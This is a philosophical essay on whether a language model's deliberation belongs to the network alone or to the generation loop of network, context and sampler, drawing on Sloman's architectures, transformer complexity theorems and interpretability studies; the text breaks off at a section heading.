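# Does the Language Model Deliberate, or the Loop of Model, Context and Sampler?

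## The generation loop and the claim about deliberation

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Engineers train it on a large amount of text until it can estimate what comes next in almost any passage, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT is the best-known product built this way. The leading models now also write out long working before they answer a difficult question. The working may switch from one unfinished approach to another, and people who read it tend to say that the model is thinking the problem over.

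It isn't entirely clear what "the model" refers to in that sentence. The network itself turns a text into a list of probabilities for the next word, and then it stops. The working exists because other software picks a word from the list, adds it to the text and runs the network again, often thousands of times for one question. If any deliberation takes place, it might belong to the network or to the whole arrangement of network, growing text and picking procedure. This is a dispute about the bearer of deliberation, meaning the thing that deliberates. It need not involve consciousness, because someone can hold that the whole arrangement deliberates and that language models have no inner life.

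### One turn of the loop

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the basic cycle in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The network takes all the tokens so far and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "To be or not to", for example, "be" gets the highest probability. One token is then added to the end of the sequence, and the longer sequence becomes the network's next input.

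The network in almost every current system is a transformer. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises these vectors layer by layer. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" stands for. The network then computes its probabilities from the final vectors. One run from input to probabilities is called a pass.

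A turn of the generation loop, then, goes as follows. The context, which is the whole text the network reads at that moment, including everything it has itself written so far, goes into the network. The network makes one pass and returns probabilities. The sampler, a small procedure outside the network, picks one token. The program appends that token to the context, and the next turn starts from there. In symbols, with $f$ for the network, $S$ for the sampler and $x_1,\dots,x_t$ for the tokens in the context:

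$$p_t = f(x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = S(p_t)$$

The loop runs until the sampler picks a token that marks the end of the text or the program reaches a length limit.

Millière and Buckner describe the simplest kind of sampler, which always picks the most probable token. Many systems instead draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same network can produce two quite different texts in reply to the same question. A setting called temperature raises or lowers the chance of drawing unlikely tokens.

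The function $f$ has no subscript because the weights, the numbers that training fixed, are the same at every pass. Any difference between what the network does at two passes must therefore come from the context. In practice, programs usually cache the vectors already computed for earlier tokens so that the network need not process the whole text again at each pass. The cache saves a great deal of computation and, apart from rounding, doesn't change the probabilities, but it makes the boundary between the network and the text harder to draw.

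For some years users got better answers to hard questions by asking a model to show its steps. Millière and Buckner explain that the most advanced models now go through an extra stage of training that teaches them to write a "reasoning trace", or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers usually do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many traces and training strengthens whatever tends to produce right answers. A model trained in this way is called a reasoning model. It has the same kind of loop as any other language model but goes through it many more times before the answer begins.

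### A worked example: making 24

The Game of 24 is a puzzle small enough to follow token by token. The player gets four numbers and must use each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, to make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), a paper on combining language models with search programs, uses the example 4, 9, 10 and 13. One solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

The solution is easy to check and harder to find. There are six ways to pick two of the four numbers and six things to do with each pair (order matters for subtraction and division), which makes 36 possible first moves. By the rough calculation in *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), four numbers allow nearly 13,000 distinct expressions. Here is an invented trace of the sort a reasoning model might write:

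> Start with 10 + 13 = 23. That leaves 4, 9 and 23. 23 + 9 − 4 = 28, too big. 23 + 4 − 9 = 18, too small. This start is not working, so go back to 4, 9, 10, 13. Try 13 − 9 = 4. That leaves 4, 4 and 10. 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. So the answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

The opening is a dead end, since no combination of 4, 9 and 23 makes 24, although the trace contains only two attempts before "go back". The whole trace is roughly a hundred tokens long and so takes roughly a hundred passes through the network. After "Start with", several numbers are plausible, and a sampler that draws at random might as easily have picked 13 and gone straight to 13 − 9. After "10 + 13 =", there is hardly any choice. When the network computes the probabilities that lead to "go back", its input contains both failed results.

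Writing out steps does not by itself produce this kind of search. According to *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023), GPT-4 solved only 4% of these puzzles even when prompted to write a chain of thought. *Algorithm of Thoughts* reports success rates of 27% for a procedure that asked the model up to ten times to refine a wrong answer, and 69% for the method of *Tree of Thoughts*, which needed about 109 queries per puzzle on average. In that method, a separate program prompts the model to propose next moves and to rate each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", then continues from the promising ones. These results are from 2023, before reasoning models, so they don't show what models can do now. They do suggest that continuing from a first move without reconsidering it is a poor way to play. If that move is 10 + 13, correct arithmetic afterwards will not solve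 the puzzle. A definition of deliberation should therefore distinguish it from written reasoning.

### Sloman's three layers

The most useful account of the difference is in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1996) by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham. Sloman proposed that human information processing combines three sorts of control, which may have evolved at different times.

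The oldest kind is reactive, meaning that every response, internal or external, happens as soon as its triggering conditions hold, unless another reaction blocks it. A reactive system can consist of neural networks, condition–action rules or a hard-wired circuit, and it can be complex. Termites, which Sloman takes to be purely reactive, build mounds with air conditioning and nursery chambers. But a purely reactive system cannot construct representations of alternative actions, evaluate them and choose among them before performing any.

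On Sloman's account, an organism needs that ability when it meets situations for which it has no ready response and must put together a new combination of actions. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, with on the order of N^K plans for K choices from N types of component. Trying them all in the world would be slow and possibly fatal, so it is better to search among them hypothetically. To do this, a deliberative system needs a memory in which it can create and evaluate temporary structures. It may have to store several at once, such as rival plans to compare before selecting one. Sloman calls this the "core difference" between a deliberative system and a purely reactive one.

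Sloman's third layer keeps records of problems and decisions during deliberation, detects when a strategy is wasting time, and intervenes. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Sloman (2008) calls it meta-management, a label from Luc Beaudoin's doctoral thesis, to suggest control as well as monitoring. In the trace for 24, "This start is not working, so go back" looks like a small example of meta-management. Sloman thinks that deliberative mechanisms can exist without this layer, though, and conjectures that in many animals they do.

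In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman complained that researchers were using "deliberative" for systems that don't deliberate. His example is an animal in which a threat activates both fighting and fleeing, and a winner-takes-all mechanism lets the more strongly activated response through. Such a system selects between options that already exist, based on their relative strength. He calls it proto-deliberative and counts it as a special case of a reactive system. A fully deliberative system can represent sequences of possible actions, or rival hypotheses or predictions, with structures that vary from case to case. It can also describe how they differ and choose between them.

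A single turn of the generation loop fits the proto-deliberative description fairly well. The context makes many tokens probable at once, and the sampler selects one. But if this counted as deliberation, a model would deliberate over every token it generates, including commas.

In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) concedes that purely reactive mechanisms could in principle provide every capability that deliberative ones provide. They would need a stored response for each situation, and he suspects that a reactive system with human abilities would be too large to fit into the physical universe. He also argues that observing a system from outside cannot determine its architecture. So whether a system deliberates depends on how it produces its behaviour. A correct answer to a 24 puzzle does not show that the system deliberated, since the puzzle might have been in its training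 data.

### A working definition

The definition below draws on these papers, but the wording and the choice of requirements are original here, and Sloman should not have to answer for them. A process is deliberative when it meets four requirements:

1. It builds two or more options, putting each together for the occasion.
2. It keeps them available while it works on others.
3. It compares them, either with one another or against a common standard.
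4. The comparison settles the outcome, so that if the comparison had gone differently, the process would have ended differently.

The requirement to build options excludes the animal that fights or flees and the sampler that chooses among ready-made tokens. The requirements to keep and compare options come almost directly from the 1996 paper. The last requirement, that the comparison drive the choice, is implicit in Sloman, who wrote as a designer and so could take it for granted that a planning program's comparisons drive its choices. It has to be explicit for someone reading a model's trace, because the trace might contain a long comparison of two options that had no effect on the answer.

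The trace for 24 contains two openings, one built on 10 + 13 and the other on 13 − 9, and the failed one stays in the context after the text moves on. The trace meets the comparison requirement least clearly, because it never compares the two openings with each other. It checks the results 28, 18 and 24 against the target and accepts the first that matches. The definition allows this because it includes the words "against a common standard", but a stricter reader could reject it. Sloman allows for many intermediate cases between reactive and fully deliberative systems, and this trace is probably one of them. A trace that drafted three designs for an experiment and ranked them by cost would be a clearer case of deliberation. The words of an invented trace cannot show whether the last requirement holds. Testing that would mean intervening in a real model's process, for example by altering "28,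 too big" partway through and seeing whether the ending changed.

### The argument in numbered premises

With the definition in place, the argument for the loop is short.

1. Deliberation is a process that meets the four requirements.
2. A single pass of the network cannot meet them at the length that hard problems need.
3. The generation loop can meet them, and sometimes does.
4. The text and the sampler are constitutive parts of the process that meets them.

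So deliberation, where language models deliberate at all, belongs to the loop.

Premise 1 is partly a decision about how to use the word "deliberate", and one could object that it makes the word too broad. If storing options and comparing them is enough, then perhaps a chess program from the 1980s deliberates, or even a thermostat with some added memory. Sloman would accept that the chess program does. He also insists that every deliberative mechanism ultimately runs on reactive machinery, so showing that each component of the loop is reactive does not by itself refute the argument.

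The qualification in premise 2, "at the length that hard problems need", is necessary because a single pass may involve a little deliberation, or something close to it. Sloman's 2010 paper lists systems that run feed-forward neural networks, in which signals travel once from input to output, among its examples of reactive systems, and a transformer's pass is feed-forward in this sense. But Sloman was writing before transformers existed, and Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a transformer trained on chess learned to look several moves ahead within its layers. The premise requires only that the amount of deliberation in a pass is limited. Theorems and experiments are needed to establish how much a single pass can do.

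Premise 3 contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the loop can meet the requirements, which is fairly easy to believe because the loop has an expanding memory and can go back to anything written there. The second is that it sometimes does meet them. This is an empirical claim about particular models, and Millière and Buckner are cautious about it. They observe that when a person works through a proof on paper, each line is a key input to the next. But they cite studies in which the content and validity of a model's trace bore surprisingly little relation to whether its answer was right, and in which models did better after training on traces that made no sense. If this were generally true, the loop would not meet requirement 4, and the second claim would be false.

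Premise 4, the main philosophical claim in the argument, is that the text in the context is a constitutive part of the deliberation, meaning a component of it rather than something that only causes, supports or records it. A data centre's power supply supports every computation there but is not part of any of them in this sense, and a log file only records what happened. In the 24 example, the rejected opening exists as an option under consideration in the form of tokens in the context. Sloman comes near to this idea when he remarks that a chess player will often stare at the board and use it as an extension of short-term memory. He counts the perceptual structures the player forms while looking as part of that memory, but he does not say that the board itself is part of anyone's deliberation. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether notebooks and similar aids can be parts of thinking,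 and the case for premise 4 has to draw on that debate.

Even granting all four premises, the conclusion also requires that a process always belong to the whole made up of its constitutive parts. Digestion seems to be a counterexample, because food is part of the process but only the animal digests. A critic could therefore accept premise 4 and still say that the network deliberates, with the text as its material. A defender's best reply is that an animal's body carries its digestion from one minute to the next, while a network with fixed weights keeps nothing of an unfinished deliberation in those weights. If someone deletes both the context and the cache, nothing remains from which the work on 4, 9, 10 and 13 could resume. That seems a good reason not to treat the text as mere material, though it is not a proof.

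### Time and parts

The conclusion combines a claim about time, that deliberation takes many passes, with a claim about parts, that deliberation includes more than the network. It is easy to argue for one claim and believe that you have established the other.

Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head needs perhaps half a minute and many steps, and on any ordinary view all of them take place inside her. Similarly, a network could feed its own internal vectors back into itself for a thousand rounds before it emits a single token. If it compared options during those rounds, its deliberation would take a thousand passes and include no text or sampler. The time claim would then be true of the network even though the parts claim was false, so the time claim does not entail the parts claim.

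Millière and Buckner report that a chain of thought lets a model solve a larger class of problems, including inherently serial ones that no single pass can solve. This strongly supports the time claim, but it doesn't bear on the parts claim, because a defender of the network can reply that the network needs many passes to deliberate, just as a person needs many seconds. Premises 2 and 3 concern time, and only premise 4 concerns parts, so confirming the first three would bring us no closer to showing that the text is part of the deliberating.

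Getting from one claim to the other requires an extra fact about how ordinary language models work. Unlike the imagined network above, a transformer in the standard loop carries intermediate results from one pass to the next only through the context and its cache. If the deliberation lasts for a hundred passes, the context connects them, so the text is indispensable. Premise 4 asserts that being indispensable in this way makes the text a part, and its critics deny this. Editing the trace and seeing the answer change would not settle the dispute, because the answer could also change if the text were only a cause.

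In *Tree of Thoughts*, ordinary code outside the network stores the candidate positions and decides which to pursue, while the network proposes moves and rates positions. Without the code, there would be only separate proposals and ratings, so it is natural to say that the search belongs to the combination. The generation loop of a reasoning model has no such program. Its candidates, ratings and decisions to turn back are all in the same text, which the network helps produce. The parts of the loop are therefore more closely integrated than those of *Tree of Thoughts*, which also makes it more tempting to attribute the deliberation to the network alone.

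### Rival answers

Four other answers compete with the loop.

The first view is that the network deliberates during its forward passes. On this view, the transformer compares options using its internal vectors, and the written trace is at most a report of that comparison. Evidence that a model looks ahead within a pass favours this view, as does every case in which a model's answer does not depend on what it wrote.

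On a more moderate position, the network deliberates over time and uses the text as a tool, but the text is not part of the deliberation. This is a version of what philosophers call the embedded view, that thinking happens inside the thinker, who uses things outside. On the opposing view, called the extended view, outside things can be part of the thinking itself. The case for the loop applies the extended view.

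Another possibility is that the simulated character deliberates. A language model can write as a patient tutor or as a villain in a play, and someone may hold that the reasoning in the text belongs to that character, roughly as Hamlet, rather than the ink or the actor, hesitates over killing Claudius. The network and the loop would then be the machinery that produces the character.

Finally, perhaps nothing deliberates, and the trace resembles deliberation because the training data contain a great deal of it. Some versions of this answer rest on a demanding idea of reasoning. Millière and Buckner discuss Paul Boghossian's condition that a reasoner must take her premises to justify her conclusion. If language models have no beliefs or intentions, then on an account like this they do not reason, even if they play the Game of 24 well. Other versions rest on the inference that these systems cannot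 deliberate because they only predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy, because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. The demanding version is harder to dismiss because it rejects premise 1, and no experiment on traces could settle a disagreement about which processes should be called deliberation.

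## How much a single pass can do

According to premise 2, a single pass cannot build, keep and compare options at the length that hard problems need. The simplest reason to believe this is that every pass has the same number of sequential steps, because it goes through the transformer's layers once, from bottom to top. A network with 80 layers runs the same 80 layers to continue "2 + 2 =" as it does to produce the first token of its reply to an unsolved problem in mathematics.

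A longer context means more work per pass but no more steps in sequence, because each layer updates the vectors for all the tokens in parallel. Attention lets a position use information from earlier positions, but the output of layer 50 at one position can affect later positions only from layer 51 on. The only thing that gets from the last layer back to the first is the token that the sampler picks.

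The limit therefore applies to serial work, where one step needs the result of another, such as drafting a plan, finding out why it fails and drafting a second plan that avoids the failure. Trying out the 36 first moves in a Game of 24 puzzle isn't serial. A network could in principle try them all at once, because evaluating one move doesn't depend on the result for any other.

### The circuit bound

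Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem about circuits, a standard mathematical model of parallel computation. A circuit consists of gates wired together without loops. Each gate takes in bits (zeros and ones) and outputs a single bit. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

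The class TC$^0$ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least $k$ of its inputs are 1 or, in the other variety, if at most $k$ are. Given the inputs 110011, an "at most 3" gate outputs 0, because there are four ones. Constant depth means that the same depth limit applies whether the input has ten bits or a million. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Despite their fixed depth, these circuits can, for example, determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones and multiply two numbers of any length.

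The theorem covers transformers whose internal numbers have $O(\log n)$ bits of precision, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the input. That is enough to point to any position in the text but too little to pack a long text into one vector. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that TC$^0$ circuits can simulate any such transformer, so a single pass can solve only problems in TC$^0$. Roughly, the simulation works because threshold circuits can compute each layer in constant depth, and the number of layers is constant. The circuits are also uniform, which means that one program with very little memory can write out the circuit for every input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the bound to levels of precision far beyond practical use, so the assumption about precision is not very restrictive.

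Horn satisfiability probably lies outside TC$^0$. Its input is a list of rules such as "if A and B are true, then C is true", facts, and combinations that must not occur, and the task is to decide whether the list is consistent. An ordinary computer does this quickly by applying the rules until nothing new follows, but the chain of inferences can grow with the list. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that no transformer of the kind they study can solve the problem in one pass at every input length if TC$^0$ ≠ P. P is the class of problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and the assumption means that some of these problems are unavoidably serial. Most complexity theorists believe it, but nobody has proved it.

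Merrill and Sabharwal also list planning among the problems out of reach for a single pass. It is a poor example of the difference between a single pass and the loop, even though it sounds closer to deliberation, because general planning is so hard that a model probably couldn't solve it by writing out a trace of manageable length either.

The bound is also weaker in practice than it sounds, because it concerns exact solutions as inputs grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that it doesn't prevent a transformer from solving small instances of difficult problems. In the Game of 24, for example, four numbers from 1 to 13 make only 1,820 different puzzles, so a network could store every solution, or a wide enough circuit could check all 3,888 sequences of three moves (36 × 18 × 6) in parallel. No theorem shows that a model needs a written trace to find (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). The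 bound does restrict long chains of dependent steps within one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their setup doesn't cover a transformer reading its own earlier output, and other theorems deal with what written steps add.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

A single pass can still do a lot within this bound, and researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out what it does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network, built from 30 million "features", units of internal activity that often stand for a recognisable concept. They used it to trace which features influenced which, then tested the resulting hypotheses by suppressing or adding features in the original network.

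Researchers asked a model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line ended with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of that line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different transition that led to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for an unrelated word, "rabbit" or "green", and the new line ended with that word in 70% of cases.

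This is clearly more than reacting to the last few words, but it is less clear that it meets the four requirements for deliberation. Two candidates are active together, so the network keeps more than one option available. But each candidate is a single ready-made word, and the experiments don't show any step at which the network compares the two. The more strongly active one may simply win, as in Sloman's animal that either fights or flees. The experiments do show that the network represents a goal early and writes towards it. Even this takes more than one pass, because the goal forms at the line break and later passes read it from the cache as they produce the line.

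It is also uncertain how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as existence proofs. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports circuits in other models that resemble the one in Haiku. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models at more than ten sizes and could decode information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three. But when they altered that information, only Gemma-3-27B depended on it. Millière and Buckner warn that decoding shows only that information is present in a network, and that an intervention is needed to show that the network uses it.

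*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter test, counting an internal representation as a plan only if it helps cause both the planned word and earlier wording that prepares for it. Some models meet this test in simple cases. For instance, a representation of "accountant" makes the network write "an" rather than "a" beforehand. When writing couplets, models often selected a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Choosing "an" to suit "accountant" is preparation, but it hardly involves weighing alternatives.

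### A workspace inside the network

A later study from Anthropic comes closer to the question of what a network can hold in mind, so to speak, during a pass. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a network has ready to put into words, whether or not it ever writes them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to a vector $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, affects the network's final vectors at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

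$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into token scores gives a short list of words that the vector makes the network more likely to write, now or later. The averaging picks out concepts that the network is generally ready to express, rather than the word it is about to write in one particular text.

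The name "workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience in which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a deliberate plan about where to go shopping. Gurnee and colleagues claim that a small set of representations in language models supports both report and flexible reasoning. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

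In one experiment, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

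A single pass can also carry out longer chains of reasoning. Opus 4.5 correctly answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and in the lens's readings 21 ranked first about 71% of the way up the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. The model reasoned serially without writing down any intermediate steps. A sum with many more operations would have to use quicker methods or run out of layers. Because 21 and 42 are stages of one calculation, the model had no options to compare.

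Another experiment did involve a choice. The researchers gave the model a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch and then to answer with one letter. The lens showed words for repeating in the happy version and words for switching in the sad one, and swapping these representations reversed the answer. So the represented strategy determines the answer, which is part of the fourth requirement. But the prompt supplied both strategies, and only the appropriate one was strongly present in the lens. A simple rule, "happy, repeat; sad, switch", would explain the result as well as a comparison would.

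The workspace seems to hold only a few ideas at a time. About 25 of the lens's directions are active at a typical moment, but many of these belong to the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the workspace's layers, and only one or two at any single layer. The model could hold two concepts at once when told to, but it had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while keeping another concept active. This suggests that the workspace has little room for comparing several detailed plans. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the lens detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and more than 90% of the variation in the network's activity lies outside the workspace. Comparisons might happen there, in a form the lens can't detect.

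Gurnee and colleagues also deleted the ten strongest workspace directions at each position. In the heaviest version of this test, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely dropped on sentiment classification and multiple-choice factual questions. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the written steps storing what the network would otherwise have to carry in its workspace. If they are right, text and internal vectors can serve the same function, at least for storing intermediate results.

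### Answers without written reasoning

Another way to measure what a single pass can do is to forbid written steps and see which questions a model still answers correctly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a set of questions that chain together facts models have already learned. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to find the age, 86, and then the element, radon, but write only the answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of such two-step questions right and 34% of three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

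These figures are high enough to refute the idea that a single pass can only look things up, but they are low for questions that most readers could answer in a minute with an encyclopedia. We can't assume that newer models are better at this, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

Some success on questions like these comes from shortcuts. The first and last items may have appeared together so often in training that the model can answer without using the middle one. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes an experiment in which removing such shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three. In the Dallas example of Lindsey and colleagues, the network was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It reached "Austin" by way of "Texas", and a direct association between Dallas and Austin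 also pushed it towards that answer.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts to rule out shortcuts. After further training on these facts, models including GPT-4o could not combine two of them without writing out the steps, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. So whether a network can combine facts in a single pass seems to depend on how it learned them. By contrast, a person can usually combine two facts learned on separate occasions when asked.

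Even a perfect score on these tests would be indirect evidence about deliberation, because a model can answer a two-step question by following one path, without comparing alternatives. The tests measure how many dependent steps fit into a single pass. For chains of recalled facts that number is small, while a reasoning model's written trace can contain hundreds of such steps.

### Training the written steps away

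In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) tried to move written steps into the network. They started with a model that wrote out its working, then gradually removed the steps as training continued, until the model gave only the answer. A small model trained this way learned to multiply long numbers without writing any intermediate results. This seems to count against the claim that the text is part of the thinking, since the network could do without the text after training.

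But multiplication is an odd place to look for deliberation. The written procedure involves no weighing of alternatives, so the text never contained any deliberation that could have moved into a single pass. Multiplication is also in TC$^0$, which means a shallow parallel circuit can do it. People work one digit at a time because of the method they use, not because the problem requires it.

A network that answers without writing out its steps need not perform the same steps internally, and may well have learned a different method. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel routes, one that estimates the sum and one that computes its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

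Further experiments are needed to find out what replaced the steps. Pan and colleagues report that when a model reasons in multiple steps within a pass, it also represents the intermediate result internally, whereas a model using a shortcut skips that result. They also describe models that had learned to do arithmetic while ignoring the order of the operands, as if 9 − 4 were the same as 4 − 9. This shortcut worked on problems in a fixed format but failed when researchers shuffled the premises.

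A better test here would use traces with dead ends, like the one for 4, 9, 10 and 13. If a model trained to omit those traces still represented 10 + 13 as a rejected opening, and altering that representation changed which opening it chose, then some of the deliberation would now take place inside the network. If it went straight to 13 − 9 with no sign of the alternative, training would have replaced deliberation with a good habit, much as a chess master sees a move that a beginner has to work out. There is reason to expect habits in many cases, since Pan and colleagues report that the amount of training data needed for silent reasoning grows exponentially with the number of steps, although a graded course of training reduces that amount considerably.

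### Options held side by side

The best evidence for deliberation within a pass comes from a much smaller system. Pan and colleagues describe a transformer that other researchers trained to find paths through tree diagrams. It worked backwards from the goal, climbing one level of the tree per layer. It used spare token positions as working memory for several partial paths at once. When the tree was too deep for its layers, it used a rule of thumb that looked one step ahead.

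This network builds structures for the occasion and keeps several of them available, so it meets the first two requirements. Whether it meets the other two is debatable. The partial paths might be pieces of a single answer rather than rivals, but the network does have to find the branch that connects to the goal, which is at least close to checking options against a common standard. The claim that a single pass never deliberates is therefore hard to defend, and premise 2 rightly does not include it. Still, the network's limit of one level per layer is a very clear example of the limit that premise 2 does describe.

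Having several candidates in a network is not enough for deliberation, though. Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, built a tiny network to predict how people respond to syllogisms. It has an "intuition" pathway and a separate "deliberation" pathway, which contains five candidate states that a learned gate weights and combines. On syllogisms held back from training, the deliberation pathway's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with human responses, against 0.73 for the intuition pathway. But Anthony doesn't claim that the deliberation pathway constructs alternative models, searches for counterexamples or revises conclusions. Combining five weighted states can improve a prediction even if the network never considers any of them as an option and rejects it.

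Premise 2 holds up reasonably well, though it is uncertain where the limit lies. Nobody seems to have measured how many rival plans a leading model can construct and compare in one pass, and the figures for recalled facts are only a rough guide. It is fairly well supported that depth constrains trained networks as well as idealised ones. Pan and colleagues describe two-step questions that a network got wrong because it worked out the first step in a late layer, with too few layers left to use the result. When researchers copied the vector from that layer back into an earlier one and reran the computation, some of the wrong answers became right. A model built to repeat its layers like this before writing anything would have a loop that doesn't depend on text.

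## What the growing context and the sampler add

Serial work that doesn't fit into one pass has to continue in another, and the standard loop can return a finished result to the first layer only as a token. The first claim in Premise 3 is that such a loop can meet the four requirements for deliberation. The context and the sampler contribute to the loop in different ways. There are theorems about the context, but the evidence on the sampler is mostly experimental and much thinner.

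### How power grows with the number of written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer can solve if it is allowed to write tokens before answering. The set of solvable problems depends on how fast the number of these tokens grows with the input length, $n$.

| Tokens written before the answer | What some transformer can solve |
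|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC$^0$ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and more |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, the second row means about ten written tokens, the third about a thousand, and the last perhaps a million. A finite-state machine tracks which of a fixed number of situations it is in. Following the order of five cups through a long series of rearrangements is such a task, and most complexity theorists believe it lies outside TC$^0$. Horn satisfiability, the problem of chaining rules to see whether they conflict, is in P, so a long enough trace makes it solvable.

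The proof shows how text can serve as memory. In it, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, in which a control unit moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. The context doesn't contain the tape itself. Each token the transformer writes records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved, so $t$ steps of the machine take $t$ tokens. To read the current square, the network adds up the recorded moves to get its position, then finds the most recent token that records a write there. Writing "go back to 4, 9, 10, 13" in the trace for 24 requires something similar, since the network has to recover an earlier position from the text.

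A procedure that drafts several plans, scores each one and keeps the best is a computer program. If it runs in polynomial time, some transformer can carry it out by writing one token per step. The process would build options, keep them and compare them, and a different score would lead to a different choice. So the loop can meet all four requirements for deliberation, even for problems that a single pass probably can't solve.

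The proof constructs suitable weights by hand, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that it doesn't show that a transformer could learn to use its steps well. The construction also idealises the network a little by assuming that attention averages equally over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, that no position attends to itself, and that the layers use a slightly generalised form of normalisation. The upper limits in the table hold without these assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would probably be too expensive in practice.

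*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for networks that store each number in a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. It proves that $T$ written tokens are enough to simulate any circuit with $T$ gates. Each token gives the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the two values it needs and computes the following gate. The paper describes writing a token back as resetting its depth to zero. The construction stores the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark token positions, so it needs a different network for every input length, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all lengths.

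They also proved that, in their setting, a logarithmic number of steps adds nothing. A trace of ten tokens, each either 0 or 1, has only 1,024 possible versions. A wide circuit can check all of them at once and pick the one in which every token follows from those before it. With a hundred such tokens, there are about $10^{30}$ possible traces. Text therefore becomes useful when, as in this case, there are too many possible traces to check in parallel.

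### Feeding the steps back

Li and colleagues tested whether written steps help only because they give a network more to learn from. They trained small transformers on four artificial tasks. One group of networks learned to write out the intermediate results and then used them as input. Another was trained to predict the same intermediate results but never received them as input. A third learned from the answers alone.

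One task was essentially the problem of the five cups. Only the networks that read their own steps solved it well. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five items. On repeated squaring, which researchers also believe to be serial, a single-layer network was enough if it wrote its steps. On addition with a fixed modulus, which parallel circuits can do, shallow networks also did well on inputs of moderate length with the extra training targets alone. The theorems predict this pattern. However, the tasks involve no weighing of alternatives, and the researchers designed the steps themselves, so the experiment supports the context's role in serial work rather than in deliberation.

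There is some evidence that networks also use text in this way after ordinary training. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", attention units that pick out the model's own earlier tokens and carry interim results forward, for example from "Step 4" to "Step 5". They compare this to a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from step to step, except that here the state is in the text. They also cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which prompting for a chain of thought brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. That fits the theory reasonably well, because in many problems in those subjects each step depends on the previous one.

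### A universal computer made from a chatbot

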